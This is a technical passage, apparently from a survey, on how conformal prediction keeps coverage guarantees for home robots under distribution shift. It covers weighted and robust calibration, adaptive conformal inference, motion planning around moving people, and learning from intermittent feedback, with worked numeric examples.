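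Good calibration alone wouldn't make such a confidence useful as an alarm. A policy that succeeds in 60% of trials and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for good and bad runs. In the *SAFE* experiments, a related measure, the average surprise of the chosen tokens, had an AUC of 48% on seen tasks and 55% on unseen ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. These results don't contradict Zollo and Zemel's, because the *SAFE* experiments tracked the measure over a whole run, whereas Zollo and Zemel mainly used the value before the first movement.

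Zollo and Zemel limit their claims to fine-tuned, token-based policies in simulation. The correction curves need trials from the tasks in question, so, like conformal calibration, they don't cover new objects. Rewording the instruction needs no such trials, but it only averages out the effect of the wording. If the policy mistakes the hearing aid for a peanut shell, "tidy the worktop" will probably produce the same confident movement as "clear the counter".

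## Guarantees for shifts of known form or bounded size

Engineers can restore a coverage guarantee for a new house if they know something about how it differs from the calibration houses. They may know how much more or less often each situation occurs there, the maximum size of the difference, or which measurable quantity, such as the number of people in a room, accounts for it. Conformal prediction has a version for each case. In practice, this information is hard to get for a private home the engineers have never visited.

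### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur in the new house

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, proved that weighted scores can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, as when a kitchen is dimmer than the calibration kitchens. Write P(x) for the probability of an input x in the calibration distribution and Q(x) for its probability in the new house. The weight of the input is the likelihood ratio

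w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

Each calibration score gets the weight of its input, and the infinitely high score that stands in for the new request gets that request's weight. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − ε of the total. The weighted calibration scores resemble a sample from the new house, and coverage there is at least 1 − ε. The engineers need the weights only up to a constant factor, which cancels when they divide by the total.

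Suppose lighting is the only difference between the houses. Dim kitchens account for 20% of calibration requests but 60% of requests in the new house, so a dim request has a weight of 0.60/0.20 = 3 and a bright one 0.40/0.80 = 0.5. Suppose also that four of the 19 calibration scenarios used earlier were dim, with scores of 0.29, 0.46, 0.62 and 0.78. The dim scenarios have a total weight of 12, and the 15 bright ones have a total weight of 7.5. The target is again 85%.

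| New request | Total weight | Weight needed | Weight up to 0.62 | Up to 0.78 | Up to 0.91 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, without weighting | 20 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 0.62 |
| Bright, weighted | 20 | 17 | 16 | 19 | 19.5 | 0.78 |
| Dim, weighted | 22.5 | 19.1 | 16 | 19 | 19.5 | 0.91 |

The minimum confidence an option needs to enter the prediction set falls from 0.38 to 0.22 for bright requests and 0.09 for dim ones. The threshold is lower for dim requests because they put more weight on the infinite score.

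Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, since a few scenarios have most of the total weight. Tibshirani and colleagues use a rule of thumb for the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here the effective size is 19.5²/39.75, or about 10 scenarios instead of 19. In their experiments, the coverage of weighted conformal prediction varied between calibration sets about as much as that of ordinary conformal prediction with a sample of the effective size.

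### Why a hearing aid has no weight

If no calibration scenario could have contained a hearing aid, then P(x) is 0 for any request that involves one, and the likelihood ratio would divide by zero. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that every input possible in the new house was also possible in calibration. Reweighting the scenarios with mugs and teapots would not help, because they contain no information about how the planner scores hearing aids.

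An object that was possible but very rare in the calibration population has a large finite weight. With 400 calibration scenarios, their weights add up to about 400, so the infinite score gets more than 15% of the total weight when the new request has a weight above 400 × 0.15/0.85, or about 71. The threshold is then infinite, so with correct weights the robot sensibly asks for help with any request that is more than about 71 times as common in the house as in the calibration population.

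The coverage guarantee may not hold when the weights are estimated. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from inputs recorded in the new setting. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from the new setting, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). In about 2% of cases, one of their classifiers gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite. They capped the probability at 0.99, which limits the weight to 99.

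Suppose an engineer uses the same cap with 1,000 calibration scenarios and 1,000 unlabelled requests from the new house. The calibration weights add up to about 1,000, so a hearing aid with the maximum weight of 99 accounts for only 9% of the total. The threshold is finite again, and the robot may act without asking on an object that was in no calibration scenario.

### Who could supply the likelihood ratio

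Tibshirani and colleagues assume that engineers know the ratio or can estimate it from a large set of unlabelled inputs from the new setting. They tested the weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from NASA airfoils, with five input variables and a 90% coverage target. To create a shift, they resampled the test data so that some inputs became more common. Averaged over 5,000 random splits, coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either of two classifiers.

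The experiment shows that the method works when the inputs are simple, but the case was favourable because one of the two classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the mathematical form of the artificial shift. The experiment's inputs had five variables, while a photograph of a kitchen has thousands of pixels. A classifier could recognise a customer's kitchen by its tiles and give every photograph of it a probability near 1, even if the tiles make no difference to the planner.

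Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a way around this problem when a single simple variable drives the change. The engineers then need only that variable's likelihood ratio, provided everything else has the same distribution once the variable is known. In one of their examples, a hospital reports how common a sensitive characteristic is among its patients without revealing which patients have it. A family could similarly state at installation what share of its requests come after dark, without sending anyone a recording. The engineers would have to assume that dim kitchens in customers' homes contain the same kinds of objects and requests as dim kitchens in the calibration set. That assumption would fail if, for example, customers had pressure cookers and the calibration kitchens did not.

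The theorem doesn't cover a change in what words mean, such as using "tea" to mean a meal. For label shift, as when a family asks for the teapot ten times as often, Angelopoulos and colleagues cite a 2021 version by Podkopaev and Ramdas, and they also mention results that guarantee approximate coverage when the weights are approximately right.

### Calibrating for every shift up to a given size

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, doubt that real shifts usually take the form of covariate shift, especially when unmeasured factors affect the outcome. They note that when other researchers rebuilt two standard image test sets by following the original procedures, accuracy fell by 3–15% on one and by more than 11% on the other. Their method limits the size of the shift but assumes nothing about its form. Engineers choose a radius, and the prediction sets must reach their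 target coverage for every distribution within that distance of the calibration distribution.

The calculation is simplest for total variation distance, because coverage can fall by at most that distance. If the radius is r, the engineers calibrate at 1 − ε + r instead of 1 − ε. With ε = 0.15 and r = 0.10, they calibrate at 0.95, and coverage in any house within the radius is at least 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. The table shows this calculation for the 19 calibration scores and the three requests from the start, each with four candidate objects.

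| Radius | Calibration level | Threshold | Set for "Bring me the blue mug" | Set for "Bring me my mug" | Set for "Bring me something for the flowers" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 1 object | 2 objects | empty |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1 object | 2 objects | 2 objects |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1 object | 2 objects | 4 objects |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | infinite | 4 objects | 4 objects | 4 objects |

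At a radius of 0.15, every set contains every option and the robot always asks, even about the blue mug. Collecting more scenarios doesn't help, because a house within this radius could have 15% of its requests in situations that never occurred in calibration, and the planner might miss the right answer in all of them. Those misses alone would reach the failure level, so the sets would have to contain the right answer in every familiar situation.

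The limit is lower when ε is small. For steps that involve the microwave, where ε = 0.01, the robot asks for help every time at a radius of 0.01. Small calibration sets also lower the limit. With 19 scenarios, the threshold is infinite at any radius above 0.10.

Cauchois and colleagues use distances called f-divergences, which average a function f of the likelihood ratio between the two distributions. For these distances, the worst threshold within the radius is an ordinary quantile of the calibration scores at a higher level, and a one-dimensional search finds that level. Their theorem requires f to grow faster than the ratio itself, which excludes total variation.

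This requirement changes which houses the guarantee covers. One of the permitted distances, the χ²-divergence, uses f(t) = ½(t − 1)². If the engineers calibrate at level β, coverage within a radius ρ is at least

β − √(2ρβ(1 − β))

With ρ = 1, a level of 0.99 is enough for 85% coverage. This radius includes a house where 15% of the scores lie in a range that held only 1% of the calibration scores. No finite radius includes a house with scores in a range that held no calibration scores, because the divergence is then infinite. This exclusion is the only reason the level never has to reach 1, however large the radius.

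A house that contains a hearing aid can still be within the radius, because the theorem concerns the planner's scores. For example, if the planner gives the right step a confidence of 0.70, the score is 0.30, which also occurs with mugs. Engineers need labelled examples of hearing aids to check this.

### Who could supply the radius

Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of radius a longstanding problem. They propose estimating from data how much shift to expect and describe the approach as well-motivated "but still heuristic".

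For a home robot, engineers could measure how much each calibration house differs from the others and choose a radius that covers most of those differences. This assumes that the customer's house differs from the calibration houses about as much as they differ from one another, so the method again assumes that houses are exchangeable.

The measurements would also need many scenarios per house. Engineers could use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which also limits the loss of coverage. But if they recorded 50 scenarios in a house whose scores had the same distribution as those in other houses, the measured distance would still average about 0.12 by chance, which is most of the 0.15 allowed. About 500 scenarios would reduce that average to 0.04.

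### Many small changes and a few large ones

Total variation distance treats small and large changes in a score alike. If a dim lamp raises every score by 0.05, the total variation distance from the calibration scores can be large even though the planner is hardly less accurate. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance distinguishes small changes from large ones by using two limits, one on the share of scores that may move any distance and one on how far the rest may move.

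Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, restate a formula by Aolaritei and colleagues for this case. In it, s is the distance that ordinary scores may move, and ρ is the share of scores that may move any distance. The engineers take the quantile at 1 − ε + ρ, plus a small correction for the size of the calibration set, and add s to get the threshold.

Suppose a lamp in a family's house raises scores by up to 0.05, and 5% of the family's requests involve a pressure cooker. With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, the threshold is the 362nd smallest score plus 0.05. The lamp's effect no longer counts against the failure level. But the engineers now have to supply both the largest score increase and the share of unfamiliar requests for the house, and that share must still be below ε.

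### Estimating the shift from unlabelled requests

A robot in a new house can record requests long before anyone labels them. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* uses these unlabeled requests to weight the calibration scores, and unlike Tibshirani and colleagues' method, it isn't limited to covariate shift.

Without the right answer, the program can still compute the score each option would have if it were correct. For "Bring me my mug", with confidences of 0.50, 0.41, 0.06 and 0.03, the right answer's score must lie between 0.50 and 0.97. The lowest score from each recorded request goes into an optimistic distribution, and the highest into a pessimistic one. The true distribution of right-answer scores lies between them. The program then adjusts the weights on the calibration scores to minimise an upper limit on the coverage gap, averaged over all values of ε.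 Optimal transport measures the distance between distributions as the least movement needed to turn one into the other.

The limits can be very wide, because a confident planner gives one option a score near 0 and the others scores near 1. The researchers therefore also tried narrower limits, based on the score of an option picked at random and the score of one drawn according to the model's own confidences. The true value usually lay between them, but the researchers can't guarantee this.

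The tests used 300 labelled calibration images and 300 unlabelled images from the new setting, with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives results for wildlife camera photographs and for ImageNet-C, a set of images deliberately corrupted with effects such as fog and noise. The optimal transport column uses the narrower limits.

| Test images | Coverage, no correction | Estimated likelihood ratios | Optimal transport | Average set, no correction | Average set, optimal transport |
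|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.2% | 24 | 46 |
| Mild corruption | 78.7% | 84.0% | 94.8% | 3 | 29 |
| Medium corruption | 58.7% | 71.7% | 93.5% | 3 | 123 |
| Severe corruption | 29.8% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 3 | 266 |

Optimal transport recovered most of the lost coverage, but the sets became very large, mostly because the model was much less accurate on corrupted images. Under severe corruption, even calibrating on labelled images from the new setting would have produced sets averaging 339 labels. Under mild corruption, those sets would have averaged only 11 labels, so the 29 in the table is partly overcorrection. A planner that chose among five options and lost this much accuracy would ask for help with nearly every decision.

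The researchers argue that unlabelled samples are often easy to collect, and they report meaningful gains with as few as 30 from each setting. This is the most realistic requirement of any method in this section, since a family might make 30 requests in the first few days. But the gains come without a guarantee at the chosen ε. The researchers also warn that the weights can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift, and they advise checking for a shift first.

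The method also depends on the shift being detectable from the scores. If the detector reports a hearing aid as a peanut shell, the unlabelled record contains no sign of a shift, so the weights barely change.

### Keeping clear of moving people

Perceive with Confidence assumes that obstacles stay still, which people don't. Lars Lindemann and colleagues published a method for planning around moving people in 2023, and Lindemann is also a co-author of two later studies that extend it. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, summarise the original method:

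1. A program predicts the path that a person will take over the next few seconds.
2. The engineers record real paths for calibration. They score each path by the largest distance, at any moment, between the predicted and the actual position.
3. The threshold is the usual quantile of these scores.
4. The robot plans a route that stays away from the person's predicted position at every moment, by at least the threshold plus a fixed safety distance.

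A new person stays within the threshold distance of the predicted path the whole way with probability at least 1 − ε, so the robot's route is safe with at least that probability. The method scores each path by its worst moment, as KnowNo does for multi-step plans.

The guarantee requires a route that keeps the robot far enough from people. If the threshold is 0.6 m and the safety distance is 0.3 m, the robot must stay 0.9 m from a person's predicted position. When someone walks down the middle of a hallway 1.2 m wide, the robot can't pass and has to back out or wait elsewhere. The guarantee also assumes that people in the house move like the people in the recordings, and that the robot's actions don't change how they move.

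### Generating calibration data that match the room

Rahaman and colleagues address the difference between the people in the recordings and those in the new setting. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density or visibility, accounts for most of the change in how others move. Their planner works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the engineers train a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, on data from several values of the quantity. To save time, it generates prediction errors directly instead of whole paths.
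2. The robot observes the quantity for a short time in the new setting.
3. The diffusion model generates several hundred synthetic calibration scores for the observed value.
4. The program takes a quantile of these scores and adds a robust margin, which covers the difference between the synthetic scores and the real ones.
5. The robot plans a few seconds ahead around the enlarged regions, carries out the first move and plans again.

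The first four steps use synthetic data to reduce the shift that the robust margin must cover, from the whole difference between the original recordings and the new setting to only the errors of the diffusion model. The margin is given by the Lévy–Prokhorov formula with ρ = 0, which adds a fixed amount to the threshold and uses none of ε.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the planner in ORCA, a simulator of agents that steer around one another. A car-like robot shared a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, and its target was 90%. Across ten test environments, the obstacles headed for destinations progressively further across the corridor. The robot observed the obstacles' average sideways speed, not their density. The diffusion model had trained on only five of the ten environments.

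| Version | Calibration data | Robust margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Lindemann and colleagues' method) | one fixed setting | none | frequent safety violations with a single plan |
| 1 | synthetic, matched to the observed speed | none | some violations with a single plan |
| 2 | synthetic, matched | estimated from test data | coverage at least at the target, near-perfect safety |
| 3 | synthetic, matched | calculated from the model's error | coverage at least at the target, near-perfect safety |

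Most violations occurred when the robot planned its route once at the start and never revised it. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where coverage had fallen. The comparison between versions 1 and 2 shows that the margin was still necessary after matching the quantity, even with data close to the real setting.

Four of the five new environments lay between ones used for training, and the fifth was just outside their range. The test therefore gives little evidence about settings far from all the training environments. Speed may also be a problem. Planning alone took 42 milliseconds per step, and the total stayed below half a second with the generation of 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores included. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real time, but the simulator's time step was 125 milliseconds.

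In a private house, the robot could measure the quantity itself, for example by counting the people in a room or estimating their walking speed. It is harder to know whether the quantity captures what matters. A toddler and a grandparent may cross the kitchen at the same average speed, but the toddler is much more likely to turn suddenly.

The robust margin also needs a radius, which Rahaman and colleagues say nobody can know without prior knowledge. If a few paths from the new setting are available, they estimate the radius from those. Otherwise, they pool data from the most similar settings they have seen, which assumes that similar values of the quantity produce similar errors. They also mention having engineers tune the radius by trial, in which case the guarantee depends on how well they tune it.

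### People who react to the robot

People may step aside, speed up or stop when they see a robot coming. A new plan can therefore change how they move, so the recordings no longer match their behavior. Making new recordings changes the threshold, which changes the plan again. Closed-loop shift creates the same circular problem for a calibrated detector. Perceive with Confidence avoids it by scoring the detector at every position in the room, but no one can record people's reactions to every possible plan.

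Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by limiting how much each new plan can change people's behaviour. The robot starts with a margin large enough to be safe and repeats its plan many times while the engineers record the people around it. They take the usual quantile q of the prediction errors, with a correction so that it holds with high probability for the recordings collected. They then choose a new margin that also allows for the reaction to the next plan:

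new margin ≥ q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

The constant κ combines how much the plan changes when the margin changes with how far people's paths move when the plan changes. Suppose the old margin is 2 m, the recordings give q = 0.8 m, and κ = 0.25. The smallest margin that satisfies the inequality is (0.8 + 0.25 × 2)/1.25 = 1.04 m. The extra 0.24 m above q allows for people reacting differently when the robot passes closer. If the next recordings also give 0.8 m, the next margin is about 0.85 m.

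In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian with 1,000 runs per round, the margin shrank and settled near 0.78, while coverage stayed at the 90% target. A version that recalibrated each round but ignored reactions had coverage near zero in the early rounds. So did versions with a fixed margin of about 0.54, because they relied on outdated recordings.

A second simulation, with one quadcopter flying among five others, was less revealing because every method avoided all collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to keep clear of everyone. The margin fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one round and to about 1 m after five, and coverage stayed above 90%. The researchers set κ to 0.6 in this simulation, but their proof that the margin converges requires κ below 1/3. The safety guarantee for each round doesn't depend on convergence.

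For a private house, someone would have to supply a safe starting margin and the two sensitivities. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a margin large enough for any plan the robot might make. Such a margin could rule out every route in a small flat. They also show how to estimate the sensitivities from data, but the proof uses limits that hold in all cases.

Such a limit may not exist for a child. The simulated pedestrian walks at a steady velocity, modified by a push away from the car that grows smoothly as the car gets closer. A small change in the car's plan therefore usually causes only a small change in the pedestrian's path. But a three-year-old who notices the robot only when it comes round the sofa may run towards it, and a slightly different route could change whether that happens.

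Collecting enough recordings is the other obstacle. With ε = 0.15 and 95% probability for each round, the correction leaves a usable quantile only if the robot repeats the same plan at least 67 times. Each repetition must be an independent sample of how people react. A family that has watched the robot cross the kitchen 20 times has got used to it, so its reactions on the next crossing are no longer an independent sample from the same distribution.

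## Recalibrating inside the new home

The methods in the previous section use likelihood ratios and radii because engineers lack scores for the right answers in the customer's house. Once the robot is installed, the family can supply those scores by labelling requests. A set of labelled requests from one house makes a per-home coverage guarantee possible, and a steady stream of them lets the robot adjust its threshold as the household changes.

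### Calibrating with the family

If a KnowNo robot collects its calibration set at home, as Ren and colleagues envisage, the user has to state the true intention behind each request. In their experiments, labelling 400 examples took about 4 hours for multi-step plans (36 seconds each) and 1.5 hours for single steps (13.5 seconds each). A program had generated the scenarios, so those times cover only the labelling. A family also has to make the requests, and 400 requests take 40 days at ten a day.

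If the labelled requests are exchangeable with later ones, the 85% coverage target applies to this house. Using fewer labelled requests gives the same average coverage but a less reliable threshold.

| Requests labelled in the house | Days at ten a day | Threshold | Chance that coverage in this house is below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 17th smallest score | 24% |
| 39 | 4 | 34th smallest | 18% |
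| 99 | 10 | 85th smallest | 9% |
| 400 | 40 | 341st smallest | under 1% |

By the sample-size formulas given earlier, 29 requests are enough for 99% confidence in at least 85% coverage, but only if the threshold is the highest of the 29 scores. Average coverage is then 97%, so the robot asks many unnecessary questions. A sample of a few dozen requests may also miss rare ones. If 2% of a family's requests involve a hearing aid, there is a 45% chance that a sample of 40 includes none of them.

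How the family collects the requests matters as much as how many they collect. Someone who invents 40 requests in an afternoon will probably phrase them more clearly than the requests they later shout from another room, so the two kinds aren't exchangeable. Labeling real requests during the first days is safer. The robot can work during that time by asking before every action, and each answer also provides a label.

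The calibration set becomes outdated when the house changes. Suppose a fifth of requests concern mugs, and the family buys the six near-identical white mugs described earlier. The prediction set for a mug request is then empty, so coverage falls from 85% to 0.8 × 0.85 = 68%. Recalibrating on 40 new requests would raise the threshold to about 0.83, the score of a mug request. "Bring me my mug" would then produce a list of all six mugs, but the sets for other requests would grow too. The robot could calibrate on only the latest 40 requests, so that old ones drop out within four days, or adjust the threshold after each decision.

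### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the failure level itself. The target ε stays fixed, while a working level εₜ determines the threshold for decision t. After each decision, the program updates the working level:

εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ × (ε − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers the working level, which raises the threshold and enlarges the next sets. When the set contains the right answer, the level rises slightly. With the 19 calibration scores used earlier, ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.05, a run might go as follows.

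| Event | Working level | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| A miss | 0.1075 | 0.78 |
| A second miss | 0.065 | 0.91 |
| Five covered decisions | 0.1025 | 0.78 |
| Two more misses | 0.0175 | infinite |

The method's guarantee follows from a limit on how far the working level can fall. When the level is below zero, the set contains every option and can't miss, so the level never falls more than γ below zero. Each miss beyond the permitted 15% lowers the level by a net γ, so the number of excess misses is at most (ε₁ + γ)/γ, where ε₁ is the starting level. That is 31 for γ = 0.005 and 4 for γ = 0.05. The guarantee requires no assumption about the data, so it holds even if the family replaces every object in the kitchen.

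| Decisions | Days at ten a day | Highest possible miss rate, γ = 0.005 | Highest possible miss rate, γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 93% | 25% |
| 100 | 10 | 46% | 19% |
| 400 | 40 | 23% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 18% | 15.4% |
| 3,100 | 310 | 16% | 15.1% |

Gibbs and Candès state the bound in both directions, because too few misses mean needlessly large sets:

|miss rate − ε| ≤ (max(ε₁, 1 − ε₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

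where T is the number of decisions. With γ = 0.005, the step size in their experiments, the right-hand side is 171/T. It takes 3,420 decisions to bring the miss rate within 5 percentage points of the target, which is almost a year of household requests. They argue that nobody can improve the bound much without assuming something about the starting level.

A larger step makes the bound useful within days, but the threshold swings widely. Gibbs and Candès chose 0.005 because it kept the working level fairly stable while still adapting. They tested it on daily stock volatility and on vote totals from about 3,000 US counties, with a 90% target for both. They ordered the counties from east to west, the order in which results tend to arrive on election night. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply whenever the time zone changed, while the adaptive method stayed close to 90%. Both series had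 thousands of predictions, and each true answer arrived before the next prediction.

### What the average leaves open

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this kind of guarantee "weaker" than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. A robot could meet an 85% target by repeatedly listing every option for 17 decisions and then none for the next three.

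After a run of covered decisions, the robot asks for help less often. With γ = 0.05, ten covered decisions in a row raise the working level from 0.15 to 0.225 and lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.55, so an option needs a confidence of 0.45 instead of 0.38 to enter the prediction set. For "Bring me my mug", the planner gave the blue mug 0.50 and the white mug 0.41, so the white mug drops out of the set. The robot then stops asking which mug the person means, even though it has no new evidence about which one they want.

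Gibbs and Candès prove a result about single time steps, for a fixed scoring rule and an environment that moves between hidden states. Coverage in each state is close to the target on average if the best working level changes little from one step to the next. This condition fits a household whose habits drift slowly. The guarantee is weakest just after a sudden change, such as a new baby or a move to another kitchen.

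### Predicting people's movements

Adaptive conformal inference suits moving people better than spoken requests, because the robot soon sees where each person went. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, use it to set the margin around a moving obstacle. At each update, the planner works as follows:

1. It observes the obstacle's position and compares it with the predictions made one, two or more updates ago.
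2. For each of these look-ahead times, it adjusts a separate working level.
3. It sets a margin for each look-ahead time from the recent prediction errors.
4. It plans a route that stays outside all the margins, makes the first move and starts again.

Their bound on the average probability of staying safe has the same form as the one for requests, with at most 31 excess misses for ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.005. But their simulated drone updates its plan 20 times a second, so it makes 3,100 updates in 155 seconds. A robot that receives ten requests a day would need 310 days to receive 3,100 requests.

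Even when the miss rate stays within its limit over many updates, the misses can cluster at a dangerous moment. At ε = 0.05, 60 of the 1,200 updates in one minute may be misses. Most misses are harmless, because the person merely steps outside the predicted region, but all 60 could fall in the same three seconds, when a child runs out from behind the sofa. The proof also covers only predictions one update, or a twentieth of a second, ahead.

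Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) show in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* that adding up the failure levels of individual checks gives a guarantee for a whole route. If each check has a failure probability of at most 1%, a route with 20 checks fails with probability at most 20%. At 20 checks a second, the bound reaches 100% after five seconds, which makes it useless. It also requires a valid failure probability for each check, which a long-run average failure rate doesn't provide.

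The guarantee of Dixit and colleagues also requires the planner to find a permitted route at every update. They simulated 1,000 throws of a frisbee at the drone for each failure level. The planning problem was solvable in 84% of simulations at ε = 0.025 and in 81% at ε = 0.05, compared with 87–98% for two other methods. In the solvable cases, the drone avoided the frisbee at least 99% of the time and made smaller detours than with the other methods. The researchers attribute the unsolvable cases to sudden jumps in the margin when the step size is too large, and they suggest adding a backup controller. In a house, the simplest backup is to stop, which may leave the robot standing in a doorway.

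### Adjusting the decision instead of the set

A prediction region grows after any wrong prediction, even one about a person on the far side of the room. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by dropping the sets. A single number λ controls how boldly the robot acts, and the program updates it according to the harm that followed:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η × (ε − lossₜ)

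The loss is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of grasps that failed, and η is the step size. The average loss after t decisions is then at most

ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K) / t

where λ₁ is the starting value. The bound makes no assumption about how the data arise, but it requires a safe setting. If λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps must not exceed ε, whatever happens. Suppose λ runs from 0 (safe) to 1, the robot starts at 0.5 with η = 0.05, and it needs ten steps to get out of the way. The excess is then at most 20/t, or 2 percentage points after 1,000 decisions.

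A planner like KnowNo can be made safe by having it ask about everything, as long as the person answers correctly, but a robot moving among people may have no safe setting. Lekeufack and colleagues simulated a robot crossing a busy junction among pedestrians recorded on video, with a target average distance of at least 2 m from the nearest person. When the older adaptive method's margins grew so large that no route was left, the robot stood still, and pedestrians sometimes walked into it.

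| Planner | Time to goal | Closest distance | Average distance | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | 0.16 m | 4.06 m | yes |
| Adaptive prediction sets, γ = 0.1 | 24.7 s | 0.79 m | 4.77 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 50 | 20.0 s | 0.61 m | 3.30 m | yes |
| Conformal controller, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | 1.27 m | 3.60 m | no |
| Always cautious | never arrived | 2.27 m | 6.29 m | no |

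The conformal controller reached the goal about 29% faster than the planner using adaptive sets and had no collisions at the three larger step sizes. But the planner that ignored people also met the target for average distance, at 4.06 m, and still collided with someone. A target for average distance therefore can't replace a limit on how close the robot gets to people. The test used one video with one start and one goal, and the recorded people couldn't step aside for the robot.

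### When nobody reports the mistake

All these updates require feedback on how each decision turned out. A robot can see where a person walked and can often detect that its gripper is empty, but it can't see that the person wanted the other mug. Gibbs and Candès limit their method to cases where the true answer arrives at every step and leave delayed answers to future work.

KnowNo receives an answer only when it asks. If its prediction set contains a single wrong option, it acts without asking, and the family may put the mug back without telling the robot. Suppose the robot makes 100 decisions. It acts without asking in 60 and is wrong in 12 of those, and it asks in the other 40 but leaves out the right option in three. The true miss rate is 15%, which matches the target.

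| What the program counts | Decisions | Misses | Working level after 100 decisions, γ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 100 | 15 | 0.15 |
| Only decisions with a question | 40 | 3 | 0.165 |
| Silence as success | 100 | 3 | 0.21 |

If the program learns only from cases where the robot asks a question, it measures a miss rate of 7.5% and raises its working level. Treating silence as approval is worse, because every wrong singleton that goes unreported then counts as evidence for asking less. A higher working level also shrinks the prediction sets, so the robot asks fewer questions and gets even less feedback.

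Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, correct for missing answers when the program knows how likely each one was to arrive. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, updates the threshold directly:

thresholdₜ₊₁ = thresholdₜ + (γ/pₜ) × (errₜ − ε) if the answer arrives

and leaves the threshold unchanged otherwise. Here pₜ is the probability of receiving the answer, and dividing by it gives rare answers more weight. In the example, the robot could ask "Was that right?" after a randomly chosen 20% of the 60 decisions it made alone. It would catch 2.4 of the 12 wrong ones on average, and each would count five times, which restores the total of 12. At ten decisions a day, this adds about one question a day.

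For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step γ, Zhao and colleagues' bound on the gap between the miss rate and ε becomes (1/γ + 1/p)/T, where p is the lowest probability of feedback. With γ = 0.05 and p = 0.2, the bound is 25/T, compared with 21/T for complete feedback. They state it for any sequence of data, but it can hold only on average over which answers arrive. If none arrives for a month, the threshold does not change, and every decision that month could be a miss.

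The probability that the robot gets feedback on an action must not depend on whether the action was wrong. A family that complains only about serious mistakes breaks this condition, and nobody knows how much weight to give its complaints. Asking about randomly chosen actions meets the condition only if the person always replies.

### ConformalDAgger

Zhao and colleagues use the method in a robot that learns from demonstrations. Their system, ConformalDAgger, builds on DAgger, an older training scheme that lets a robot act, collects an expert's corrections and retrains the robot on them. In ConformalDAgger, the robot puts a calibrated interval around each movement it plans and hands control to the expert when the interval grows too wide. The researchers tuned the width that triggers a handover by hand, so the coverage guarantee applies to the intervals and doesn't limit how often the robot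 acts wrongly. They assume that the expert always responds when the robot asks and also steps in unprompted 20% of the time.

In simulation, a robot carried a cup to the place an expert preferred, retraining after each of 15 rounds. In round five, the expert switched to a different place. The expert's share of control time rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but only to about 30% with EnsembleDAgger, which asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and settled near 0.2, compared with 1.0 and 0.4 for EnsembleDAgger. The extra corrections helped ConformalDAgger learn the new place sooner.

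When the researchers changed the robot's starting position but kept the expert's preferences the same, ConformalDAgger performed only about as well as EnsembleDAgger. This test is closer to a move into a new house than a change in preferences is, but a new starting position is still a much smaller change than a new kitchen.

They tried the method on a real seven-joint arm, which wiped a marker line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The arm first learned from 50 straight-line demonstrations. During 25 further runs, the expert switched to a zigzag, and ConformalDAgger asked for clearly more help than it did when the expert kept to straight lines. The researchers judged by eye that, after retraining, its zigzag was more distinct than those of the arms trained with EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. To keep the rate of unprompted corrections at 20%, their interface prompted the expert at random, so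 the probability in the formula was correct by design. They point out that their guarantee is asymptotic, whereas robots normally work over a finite period.

Tests of these adaptive methods used stock prices, election results, recordings of pedestrians, simulated robots and a whiteboard. None ran for months with a family, whose members might tire of being asked whether the robot was right.

### Betting against exchangeability

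A robot can also check for signs that its calibration no longer fits the house. Once the correct answer to a request is known, the robot ranks that answer's score among all earlier scores. The p-value is the share of scores, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new one. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) describes a test based on these p-values, which are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if the data are exchangeable.

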